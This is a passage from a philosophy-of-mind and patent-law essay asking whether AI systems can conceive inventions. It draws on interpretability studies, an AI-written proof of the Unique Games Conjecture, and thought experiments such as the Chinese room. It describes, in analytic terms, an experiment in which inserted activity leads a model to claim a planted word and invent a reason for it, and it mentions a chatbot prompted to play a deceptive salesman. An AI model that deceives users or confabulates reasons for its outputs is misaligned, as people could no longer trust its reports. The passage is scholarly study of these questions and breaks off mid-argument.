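This is good evidence that a state can come before the words and steer them, which covers much of requirement 1 and the guiding part of requirement 4. But the idea is only one word and has to last for only one line. Since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, a patent court might also say that the model had not yet settled on either.

Later in 2025, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model can detect an idea inserted into its activity. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern for a concept, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. When the pattern came from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. At the best settings, it succeeded in about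 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no insertion.

In another test, Lindsey wrote an irrelevant word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. So the model seems to check its earlier states when it judges whether it meant something, and tampering with those states can make that judgment wrong.

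These tests require more than patent law does, so a success rate of 20% is weaker evidence against appreciation than it seems. The chemist in *Heard v. Burton* had to recognise the alumina in his catalyst, but he didn't have to observe his own thoughts. It matters more whether a model registers the important features of what it is working on.

An Anthropic study from July 2026 comes closer to that. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, or what it "could talk about, if asked", as Anthropic puts it. They measured how a small change in activity at one layer of the network affects the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

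J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the network's activity at a given layer and position. Combined with the network's own table for turning activity into words, J gives a ranked list of words that the current activity tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging separates concepts the model is generally ready to put into words from those that only affect the next word in a particular text. The researchers call the activity identified by this method the "J-space".

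In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but the method picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the request nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another example, the method showed the model noticing a bug in code it was reading. That is recognition of a feature in an object, which is roughly what requirement 6 is about.

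The J-space also affects what the model does. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. The same states therefore seem to serve both for reporting a thought and for acting on it, as the role of conception requires.

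These results also bear on psychofunctionalism, the version of functionalism that seemed least favourable to machines. The researchers took their criteria from global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the theory, and Lionel Naccache reviewed the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and found several close similarities with the human case. But the match is partial, because the broadcast in the brain depends on signals that loop back, whereas in the model it happens within a single forward pass.

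In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) treats the J-space study as decisive evidence that processes like human deliberation determine what current models write. The study makes a weaker claim and describes its method as approximate and incomplete. The basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. If a model had the idea for Thaler's container, the method might show "fractal" and "interlock", but not that the wall has the same thickness throughout or that its pits fit another container's bulges. Those words alone, like DABUS's chains, would not amount to a definite idea.

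### A worked example: the Unique Games proof

The next question is whether a machine can have an idea that is detailed enough. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody can patent a theorem, but this proof depends on a new construction, so it is a fair test of the requirements.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes a value from a fixed list. Each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Checking whether some assignment satisfies every constraint is easy. The unique games conjecture states that, given a long enough list of values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some assignment satisfies, say, 99% of the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%. NP-hard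 means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof gives a procedure for turning any logical formula of a standard type into such a puzzle. If something makes the formula true, then some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, and otherwise every assignment fails nearly all of them. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of what is new in OpenAI's release, identifies the central device as a "latent alphabet gadget". It has a decoder C that turns a long binary string x into a short one, with the property that

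C(x + k) = C(x) + k

for every short string k. The gadget then adds random noise to x. The noise rarely changes what the decoder returns, so an honest solution to the puzzle survives it. But any sufficiently rich family of linear measurements on the long string detects the noise at least one time in eight, which is what the proof needs to rule out false solutions. Barak, Kothari and Steurer had tried to get past the same obstacle in 2018 with more complicated tests, but could not fit them into a full proof. The new proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise.

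The three requirements about content are the easiest to check. The construction is a particular solution, not just a plan to prove the conjecture, and it includes every part that the theorem needs. The release contains a 475-file version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version covers the full statement, so a skilled person has no gap to fill with research.

The proof is hard to understand. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the device a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and got a clear statement of the device's properties by asking Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, to combine claims from all over it. But poor writing doesn't make an idea incomplete. The procedure's purpose is to prove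 the theorem, and it does that without anybody running it. This answers a stricter judge who might object that nobody could run it, since its size grows like a tower of exponents, and a tower of just five twos already gives a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

The idea was also settled, at least by the end. The gadget has exactly the properties needed for an existing theorem to apply unchanged, and the rest of the argument relies on them. That would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in the system had kept track of the gadget's purpose. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, much longer than it takes to write a line of verse.

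The evidence on appreciation is mixed. Xie makes two observations about OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning on this problem. First, the prompt asked about the limits of a standard approximation method, and the model took up the conjecture as a step towards answering that. So the model linked the idea to a goal, and no person picked this particular problem. Second, according to the summary, an earlier theorem gave only "existence of one fiber" and the proof needed a further argument. So the model identified what was missing from known work, which is a large part of recognizing what is new.

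On the other hand, Moshkovitz complained that the paper cites earlier methods without explaining why they work here despite results that seem to rule them out. The model's confidence is not a reliable guide either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within four days of the release OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that the model attempted. It matters who or what selected those 372. If a system wrote thousands of proofs with equal confidence and left a checker to find the good ones, it would have ideas but no appreciation of them, and the law would look to whoever recognised the good ones. The reasoning summary is evidence that the model did not work this way on Unique Games, but it is not evidence about the rest of the release.

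A court would be cautious about accepting the summary as corroboration. OpenAI wrote or generated it and has a commercial interest in how it reads, and Leech and colleagues object to calling such a compressed account "reasoning traces". The summary is closer to an inventor's later recollection than to a notebook page. The dates could also cause trouble. The paper is dated 23 September, but Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the problem, was getting messages about an AI proof on 11 September. In an old-style contest over who invented first, lawyers would have argued at length over those twelve days.

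The Lean files prove the theorem, but they don't show that something in the model held the idea, which is requirement 1. The functionalist infers that from the idea's role. Some state has to explain how the gadget, the goal and the rest of the proof fit together, and an idea of the gadget is the obvious candidate. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it as directly as Anthropic's researchers confirmed the planned rhyme. The detailed construction came from an unreleased OpenAI model, not from Claude, where the internal states were measured.

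### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine compares what somebody has typed so far with this list and replies with the next line of a matching conversation. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it could talk about bottles as well as any engineer.

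Block's machine is a serious problem for defining ideas by behaviour alone, but much less of one for defining conception by its role, which includes what causes a state and how it connects to other states. The machine's reply about an interlocking bottle doesn't come from work on a problem, and it guides nothing except the next line. The programmer who wrote the reply had the idea, and the machine copied it.

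Some critics think that language models are machines of this kind. Lin disagrees because training leaves a model with a compressed summary of patterns in language, not a table of stored replies. A table covering every possible text of 100 words would also be too large to store, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 such texts and the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. A related complaint, that these models only predict the next word, confuses the task a model is trained on with how the model does it, as Sekatskaya argues. If predicting text well requires a model of the world, training may produce one.

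A more modest form of the worry is that models sometimes repeat their training data, and can borrow the structure of an argument without repeating its words. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns in OpenAI's release. A copied idea would fail the first item in the role, however well the model used it afterwards. A literature search found no match for the Unique Games gadget. An AI system did the search, but Moshkovitz, who knows the field, also thought the gadget was new.

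### How fine the role has to be

A functionalist can make almost any system pass or fail by choosing how much detail to include in the definition of an idea. A thermostat has ideas if an idea is any state that leads to a useful result, but only humans have them if the state must also be forgotten overnight and recalled later, as human ideas often are. Sekatskaya notes that functionalists have not agreed how close a functional similarity must be before one can infer consciousness, and they have the same problem with ideas.

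Patent law helps a little here, because its requirements already identify which details matter for conception. No court has required a human inventor to forget at a particular speed, so a theory of mind that disqualified a machine on that ground would be adding a new requirement. But the law cannot settle the question alone, because judges deciding cases about people could leave unstated any requirement that all humans meet.

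### Whether a machine's states are about anything

A state might perform its function inside a machine perfectly and still not be about bottles. A state fills the role of conception only if it "specifies" a solution, which requires it to have content, and philosophers disagree about where content comes from.

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed causal theories, on which a state is about bottles if bottles reliably cause it in suitable conditions. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with bottles, but people who had seen bottles wrote the text. Someone who has only read about Canberra in a book can think about it because a chain of causes links them to the city through the book. A similar chain links the model to bottles, although the reader, unlike the model, can usually also check the book against the world. Models that process images or control equipment have a more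 direct connection.

In evolutionary theories, such as Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's, what a state represents depends instead on its history. A state in a frog's brain represents food because tracking food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Training a model is also a selection process, since it keeps the connections that reduce error. But if a state survived only because it helped to predict the word "bottle", it may represent the word rather than bottles. This objection is fairly strong for a model trained only on prediction. It is weaker for models also trained on tasks such as writing programs that run, because success then depends on more than matching text.

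Inventions, human or machine, complicate both theories. When somebody conceives an invention, it usually doesn't exist yet, so it cannot have caused the idea, and nobody's ancestors survived by tracking it. The idea has to get its content from simpler concepts, such as "wall", "pit" and "bulge", and from how they are combined. For a machine, the question is then whether those simpler concepts are about anything. The case for DABUS is weak if its concepts are like its concept of money, which it learned from four words. The case for machines is easier to make in mathematics, because numbers and codes don't cause anything. A causal theorist who denies that OpenAI's model had thoughts about binary strings has to explain how Moshkovitz can have them.

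### Ideas that end with the session

Robinson's definition calls for a "definite and permanent idea", and a language model's ideas often don't last. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in these systems. The weights, the strengths of the network's connections, hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed during ordinary use. The context holds the current session, including any documents the model has read. External stores, such as files and logs, sit outside the model until software feeds them back in. A new idea exists in the context at first. If the session ends before anyone saves the text, the model doesn't retain the idea.

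In patent law, though, "permanent" mostly means settled. The CRISPR judges asked whether later work changed the substance of the idea, not how long Jinek would remember it. An inventor who explains a complete invention to her lawyer and loses her memory in a car crash that evening has still conceived it. On this reading, it is enough for an idea to last until the work is finished.

Saved files make it harder to say who holds the idea. A new session that reads yesterday's notes has to form the idea again from the text, and *Bosies v. Benedict* illustrates that a reader may understand a note differently from its writer. If the files count as part of the agent's mind, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the memories of the Smallville agents, then the agent with its files has the idea from one day to the next. The model alone is a worse candidate, since the same weights may be running thousands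 of sessions at once, nearly all about something else. Without files, the holder is a single session, which may last only a few hours.

DABUS does better on permanence than most language models. On Thaler's account, the chains that reach a hot button survive in the network after the run ends. DABUS's ideas may well be permanent in the everyday sense, but it is hard to show that they were ever definite.

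## Interpretivism: an idea is what best explains behaviour

A functionalist infers an inner state from behaviour and then, ideally, looks for it, as Anthropic's researchers did with the planned rhyme. Interpretivists think a system has an idea if treating it as having one is the best way to make sense of what it does, and that there is nothing further to look for. This would make machine inventors easier to investigate, because an outside observer could in principle see everything relevant. Patent judges do something similar, since they can't observe an inventor's thoughts directly.

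### Predicting what a system will do

Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version, distinguished three ways to predict behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer uses physics. From the design stance, she assumes the thing will do what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program asks which move a good player who wanted to win would make, rather than calculating voltages or reading the code. Dennett held that any system this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", a line that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote.

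This sounds as if beliefs were only a convenience for the observer. Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), answered with a picture. He had a program print a grid of 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, then corrupt it with varying amounts of noise. Anyone can describe a grid by listing all 900 dots, but it is often shorter to describe the blocks and list the exceptions. If the noise flips each dot with probability p, the exceptions take about

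900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Specifying which dots depart from the blocks takes about 73 bits with 1% noise and about 730 with 25% noise, so describing the data as blocks is still shorter than listing every dot. With 50% noise it takes the full 900 bits, and there is no pattern left to describe. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour.

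He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open. He also defined his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost. It exists in the same sense as a centre of gravity, but only centres of gravity are useful to physicists.

DABUS does poorly on this test. Thaler's account of the system, with its random disturbances and fixed hot buttons, already predicts everything he reports it doing, so we don't need to describe it as wanting convenient bottles and realising that fractal walls would help. A thinker with an idea about bottles would also do further things, such as adapting the design for square bottles or objecting to a drawing with smooth walls, and Thaler's account gives no reason to expect either from DABUS.

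Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a more explicit standard to ChatGPT. According to *Mask or Mind* (Berger and Dung, 2026), the standard is that a theory attributing beliefs and desires must have the best combination of accuracy, precision and tractability. "It will write something helpful" is usually accurate but not precise. A calculation from the network's billions of connections would be accurate and precise, but no person could do it. "It wants the bottles to hold together, and it thinks the pits are too shallow" predicts the next step well enough, and anybody can use it.

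### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson started from language instead of prediction. He imagined a radical interpreter who has to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of what the speaker thinks. She hears him make the same sounds whenever it rains. She could work out what the sounds mean if she knew what he believed, or what he believed if she knew what the sounds mean, but she knows neither.

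In Davidson's account, the interpreter starts with the principle of charity. She assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things around him, so the sounds he makes when it rains probably mean that it is raining. Without this assumption, she could take them to mean anything, as long as she also credited him with a strange enough belief. She can still find him mistaken once she understands enough of what he says. Davidson thought that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn".

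Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a frog or even a thermostat, but Davidson denied that creatures without language think at all. If a dog chases a cat and then barks up an oak, nothing the dog does would settle whether it thinks the cat is in that oak, in the oldest tree in the garden, or in the tree the cat climbed last week. A speaker could make clear which of these he meant. Davidson also argued that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, because a believer has to grasp that he might be wrong. Finally, he thought that thoughts get their subject matter from a shared world. Two creatures' thoughts are about a tree, rather than the light reaching their eyes, because both creatures respond to the tree and to each other's responses.

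A language agent uses language, at least in the sense an outside interpreter could observe. It also behaves as though it has the concept of a mistake when it notes that a simulation contradicted its assumption and corrects the drawing. It is harder to show that the agent shares a world with the people it talks to. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes chat as a workspace in which the user and the model each predict the other and adjust when the prediction fails, but this gives them only the conversation in common. An agent that orders a prototype and hears from an engineer that the bottles slip has a better claim to a shared world, because it and the engineer are both responding to the bottles.

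So although Davidson's view is stricter than Dennett's about animals, it could imply that some language agents have thoughts and dogs don't. It gives no grounds for attributing thoughts to DABUS, whose "pidgin language" is hardly enough for an interpreter to work with.

### Do courts already work this way?

Patent judges work much as a radical interpreter would. They read notebooks, drafts and emails and ask which account of the inventor's thinking best explains them. In the CRISPR dispute, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board concluded from Jinek's complaint about parameters and Doudna's proposal for new versions of Cas9 that the idea was still changing.

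The way patent law proves conception doesn't settle what conception is, so it doesn't show that the law is already interpretivist. A geologist infers an ancient earthquake from displaced layers of rock, but the earthquake didn't consist of displaced rock. The judges in the AZT case made a similar distinction when they located conception in minds and not on paper.

Interpretivists can accept this, because they don't equate an idea with the surviving documents. If an inventor's only notebook burns, the fire doesn't change what she would have said and built the day before, and somebody who had followed her closely enough would have known about the idea. She conceived the invention but can't prove it. A court could only choose between interpretivism and its rivals if two people would behave identically in every possible situation but only one of them had the idea. No evidence could tell those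 two people apart, so the case law is compatible with interpretivism but doesn't give it much support.

Interpretivism fits badly with the old contests over who invented first, which depended on dates, because a pattern in behaviour, like a habit, may have no exact starting date. Courts avoid this problem by placing the burden of proof on one party, which loses if the date stays unclear.

The comparison refutes one argument against machines, that nobody can look inside them to check for an idea. Nobody inspected Janet Rideout's mind before accepting that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived the use of AZT. A better argument against machines is that less had to be proved from the documents in her case, because nobody doubted that she had a mind. For a machine, the same kind of document would also have to be evidence that it has a mind.

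### An agent's log as a notebook

Suppose a drinks company asks an AI agent for a way to hold six bottles together without a plastic ring. The agent runs searches and rejects drafts that use glue and magnets. At 14:10 it writes a note proposing bottles with walls of constant thickness, with pits that fit the bulges on the next bottle. It produces a drawing file, runs a simulation in which the bottles slip, deepens the pits, reruns the simulation and drafts a patent description. The next day an engineer asks why the thickness has to stay constant, and the agent replies that solid bulges would use more plastic.

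This is better evidence than many human inventors could offer. A person of ordinary skill could probably make the bottle from the note and the drawing. Separate software recorded the times and ran the simulations, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account alone. Deepening the pits looks like adjusting a settled idea, though a strict tribunal might ask, as the CRISPR judges did, whether the bottles would have held without it.

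The agent's answer to the engineer is weaker evidence, because a model can often explain a design it has just read, whoever made it. The engineer could test this by giving another session a stranger's design and asking the same kind of question. If the answers are equally good, the agent's answer shows that it understands the bottle but does not settle whether the agent conceived it. A human inventor's testimony has the same weakness, which is why courts want corroboration.

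The log differs from Jinek's notebook, since he still had the idea in his head when he closed it. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right to treat an agent's files as part of its mind, the note from 14:10 is part of the idea as well as evidence of it, and if somebody deletes the note and restarts the agent, it may go back to magnets. An investigator can also restore the files as they stood at 14:11, run the agent again and see whether it goes on to build the same bottle, which nobody can do with a person. Interpretivists have a particular reason to run this test, since they care about what a system would do as well as what it did.

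### One transcript, two interpretations

Reruns matter because a transcript can fit two incompatible accounts. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. A person normally chooses the object at the start, but a chatbot may not have chosen one at all. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers just as well.

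The hidden object could also be an invention. The agent tells the engineer that it has thought of a way to hold the bottles together, and she questions it before letting it explain. It answers that the solution needs no glue or extra part, that it changes the bottle's shape, and that the change covers the whole surface. Then it describes the wall with the pits and bulges.

On one interpretation, the agent had the design before the engineer's first question. On the other, it began with nothing definite, each answer ruled out some possibilities, and the design came together only in the last reply. Both interpretations fit the whole conversation. The principle of charity slightly favours the first, because it makes the agent's opening remark true, but people also say they have a solution when they only feel close to one. The difference would matter in a dispute over inventorship. If the design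 came together only in the last reply, the agent had no definite idea for most of the conversation, and the engineer's questions may have helped to determine the design.

Suppose an investigator reruns the conversation a hundred times from just before her first question, asking the same questions each time. If the agent ends with pits in 30 runs, ridges in 25 and something else in the rest, it probably had no definite design at the start. But ending with pits in 95 runs wouldn't prove that it had one. Nearly everyone who multiplies 17 by 24 gets 408, though none of them had that number in mind beforehand. In the AZT case, the judges likewise refused, for the sixth patent, to treat an idea that the scientists could easily have had as one that they did have.

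An interpretivist can look for finer evidence, for instance by interrupting the agent and making it state the design at once. Somebody who already has 408 in mind can say it immediately. But a quick answer might also come from a quick calculation, and the investigator would have to look at the network's internal activity to rule that out. Behaviour alone often seems insufficient to establish when an agent first had an idea.

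### Which thing has the idea

Calling the thinker "the agent" leaves unclear what the thinker is. It could be the model, meaning the trained network that a company runs for all its customers, or a single running copy of it. It could also be the character that the user seems to be talking to, such as a helpful assistant with a name, or the user and the machine together.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The conversation runs as a series of steps, which he calls a thread because each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reviews the alternatives Chalmers rejects. The model's weights are only numbers until a computer runs them. A company may move one chat between several computers, each of which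 handles many chats. It can also switch models partway through a chat, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Jonathan Birch thinks this continuity is an illusion. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he points out that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the step after that, with only the text connecting them. Chalmers compares the thread to an online shopping cart, according to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*. Computers around the world keep track of the cart, but it is still real, and whatever a customer puts in it stays there.

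Interpretivists can choose on principle, by picking the subject whose supposed beliefs and goals predict the most. That counts against the model, since most of its sessions have nothing to do with bottles. A commenter on the blog pauldfr, apparently Goldstein, blames much of the talk about personas on a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. He would instead assign beliefs to agents that correspond roughly to single conversations.

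#### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues suggested that a chatbot plays characters, much as an actor does. If somebody instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, it behaves like a dishonest dealer, and it is useful to describe the dealer as wanting to deceive. But the intention belongs to the character. There is no actor with hidden motives behind it either, because on their account the system is "role play all the way down". (Berger and Dung note that Shanahan later allowed that intentional terms may suit some of these systems.)

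Role play gives interpretivists another case in which two accounts predict behaviour equally well. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a long-winded bard. An observer could predict the game well by positing four minds, one for each player and one for each character. The observer could predict it equally well by positing only the two players' minds, each with beliefs about the characters and a desire to keep the game going. The second account is simpler and also explains what happens when Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules, so the queen has no mind of her own.

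Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because they find no good candidate for the player. Several models may produce one character, and outside of conversations even models trained as assistants tend to produce text that makes no psychological sense. They conclude that, if interpretivism is true, the character plausibly has a mind. Their argument depends heavily on the model having no psychology of its own. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic found that some internal states are used both to report a thought and to guide action, a finding the functionalists relied on.

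Role play matters less for invention than for deception. An actor can play a man in pain without being in pain, but an actor who improvises a complete and workable design for a bottle has really produced one. In ordinary fiction, the idea belongs to the actor or the author, so a novelist who gives a character a workable gadget and describes it fully enough has conceived the gadget. Anyone who thinks a machine is only role play, with nobody behind the characters, has no author to credit and must say either that the character had the idea for the bottle or that nobody did.

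The idea seems to belong to the thread more than to the character. Congdon objects to talk of a model's beliefs because a single prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain with opposite beliefs. But if the engineer tells the agent to talk like a pirate, it can still explain how the pits and bulges fit, because the design is still in the conversation. Although desires and opinions may belong to characters, technical ideas seem to stay with the thread and its files.

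Keeling and Street also hold that the character emerges between the user and the model rather than inside either. If ideas arose in the same way, the design in the twenty-questions example would belong to the pair as a unit. Patent law has no category for that. It recognises joint inventors, but each must contribute to the conception as an individual.

### Thermostats, Martians and imitation

Critics often object that the intentional stance attributes minds too easily. On this stance, a thermostat closes its switch because it "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" it is cold. Chalmers says the same of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, and therefore speaks only of "quasi-beliefs", states that an interpretivist would count as beliefs, without claiming that they really are. Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many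 ways, after many different signals, and all those episodes have in common is that it wants food and does what it thinks will get it. One simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so attributing a desire to it explains nothing more.

Bennett's rule also covers a program that breeds antenna designs, which is a more relevant case than the thermostat. The program makes random changes, scores the results and keeps the best, and it may produce a detailed antenna that no engineer would have drawn. Those three steps explain all of its behaviour, so under the rule the program has no idea of the antenna, however good the antenna is. An agent that searches, drafts, tests, explains and revises is much harder to summarise in that way.

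Another objection is that interpretation depends on the interpreter. Dennett replied with a story about a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics but has never heard of beliefs. An Earthling overhears one side of a phone call and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same prediction through an enormous calculation, and finds the Earthling's success "marvelous and inexplicable", as Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him. The story is meant to show that beliefs are there to be found, even if an observer misses them.

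Keeling and Street offer a similar test using the film *Cast Away*, in which Chuck, a stranded man, befriends a volleyball named Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, we would have no reason to expect the two men to agree on what Wilson would do next. By contrast, two users of a chatbot can separately predict what it will do, see what it does and correct their predictions in the same direction.

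These replies work better for Dennett's standard of short descriptions than for Goldstein and Lederman's requirement of tractability, because how easy a prediction is depends on who makes it. A second copy of a model, given the same random numbers, could predict the first exactly without any notion of belief. But it would do so by repeating the whole computation, so the shorter description in terms of beliefs would still be available to anyone who looked for it.

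The objection from imitation applies specifically to language models. They learned from human writing, including many accounts of people who suddenly saw the answer, so they will sound like inventors whether or not they have invented anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that a chatbot that stays consistent for longer may only strengthen the illusion.

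In a clear example from Berger and Dung, a GPT model said that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. Interpretivists can reject that report by their own standard, because accepting it would mean predicting a racing heart in a model that has no heart. They need not believe what a system says about itself, and the best interpretation of such a remark is that the model is continuing human text in a typical way.

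A new technical design is harder to explain as imitation. Copying could explain the agent's tone, but it explains the bottle only if somebody had already described such a bottle. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, make a related point about names. A model's words might inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, as a photocopy does from the original. That is harder to argue when a model coins a new name for a new thing, and they suggest that the model could refer to the thing because it has beliefs and intentions of its own.

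Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, would resist this. On his view, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within its users' game of make-believe. The engineer who reads the note about pits and bulges would then be the first to have the idea. That is plausible for a chatbot whose words have no effect until somebody reads them, but less so for an agent that reads its own note, runs a simulation and deepens the pits before any person has seen the design.

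## Whether conceiving needs consciousness, understanding or intention

Functionalists and interpretivists can both accept that some machines have ideas. People who disagree usually say that conceiving an invention requires understanding, consciousness or intentions, and that machines lack them. These objections are separate, because an engineer can understand bottles without intending to invent one, and she can be conscious without understanding bottles.

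### Understanding, and a man who follows rules

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers concluded that such programs understand stories.

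Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people hand in, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer following the same rules would do, but he understands no Chinese.

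Suppose a drinks company hands in a request, in Chinese, for a way to hold six bottles together without a plastic ring. The man follows his rules and hands back a full description of a bottle whose wall has pits that fit the bulges on the next bottle. An engineer who reads Chinese could build it, but the man doesn't know that the description is about bottles.

Applied to inventions, the argument runs:

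1. Nobody conceives an invention without understanding what the idea is about.
2. A person could run any program that produces a working design without understanding the design.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.
4. An AI system has nothing else that could give it understanding.
5. So an AI system does not conceive the inventions it produces.

Patent law supports premise 1. A typist who copies out a patent application in a language she can't read has every detail of the invention in front of her, but she has not conceived it. The understanding needed to conceive an invention is much less than knowing why it works, which *Diamond Rubber* does not require. It is probably closer to what Lin calls functional understanding, which shows in the tasks a system can reliably perform, than to fully human understanding.

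The inference that the program doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't is much less secure. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of this and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also thought the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things, including stomachs, which process information at some level of description.

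The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the philosopher David Cole's better version of the reply. If somebody asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what he had for breakfast, the answers will reflect memories and opinions that the program supplies, not Searle's. The same room could also answer questions in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. Any understanding would therefore belong to somebody other than the man, and we can't judge it by his ignorance. In the bottle case, the engineer might ask why the wall has the same thickness throughout and receive a good reason that the man has never thought of.

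Memorising the rules doesn't change this, because people lack access to much of what goes on in their own heads. In Jack Copeland's example, parts of the mind solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could write them down.

Searle complained that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. This is fair, since the reply shows only that his argument doesn't rule out understanding. Evidence that a machine understands its design has to come from what it does with the design and from its internal states. Searle also objected that the reply would credit a stomach with understanding, because a stomach can be described as processing information. That objection is easier to answer, because a stomach does nothing like revising a drawing after a failed test.

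Scale is another reason to distrust the thought experiment. A language model with 100 billion connections needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it writes. At one operation per second, the man would take over 6,000 years to produce each one. Searle's argument requires only that this be possible in principle, but it is hard to see why anyone's intuitions about such a process would be reliable.

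In the robot reply, the computer has a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera only sends more symbols into the room, and that the man might be moving the robot's arms without knowing that there is a robot. Searle also pointed out that anyone who needs the camera has conceded that a program alone is not enough for understanding. Jerry Fodor accepted that concession in 1980, but argued that Searle had shown only that a man in the middle is the wrong kind of link to the world, and that other links might still work.

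The concession barely weakens the case for machine inventors, since an agent that tests real prototypes has such links, whatever is true of its program alone. Searle also accepted that machines can think. He called brains machines, and he expected an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain to think as well. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. So even if the Chinese room argument succeeded completely, it would not justify a permanent rule against artificial inventors.

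### Consciousness and what thoughts are about

Some philosophers hold that thoughts are about things only because of felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out the main versions of this theory. Against machine inventors, it gives the following argument:

1. An idea for an invention is a contentful state.
2. Every contentful state is an experience or gets its content from experiences.
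3. AI systems have no experiences.
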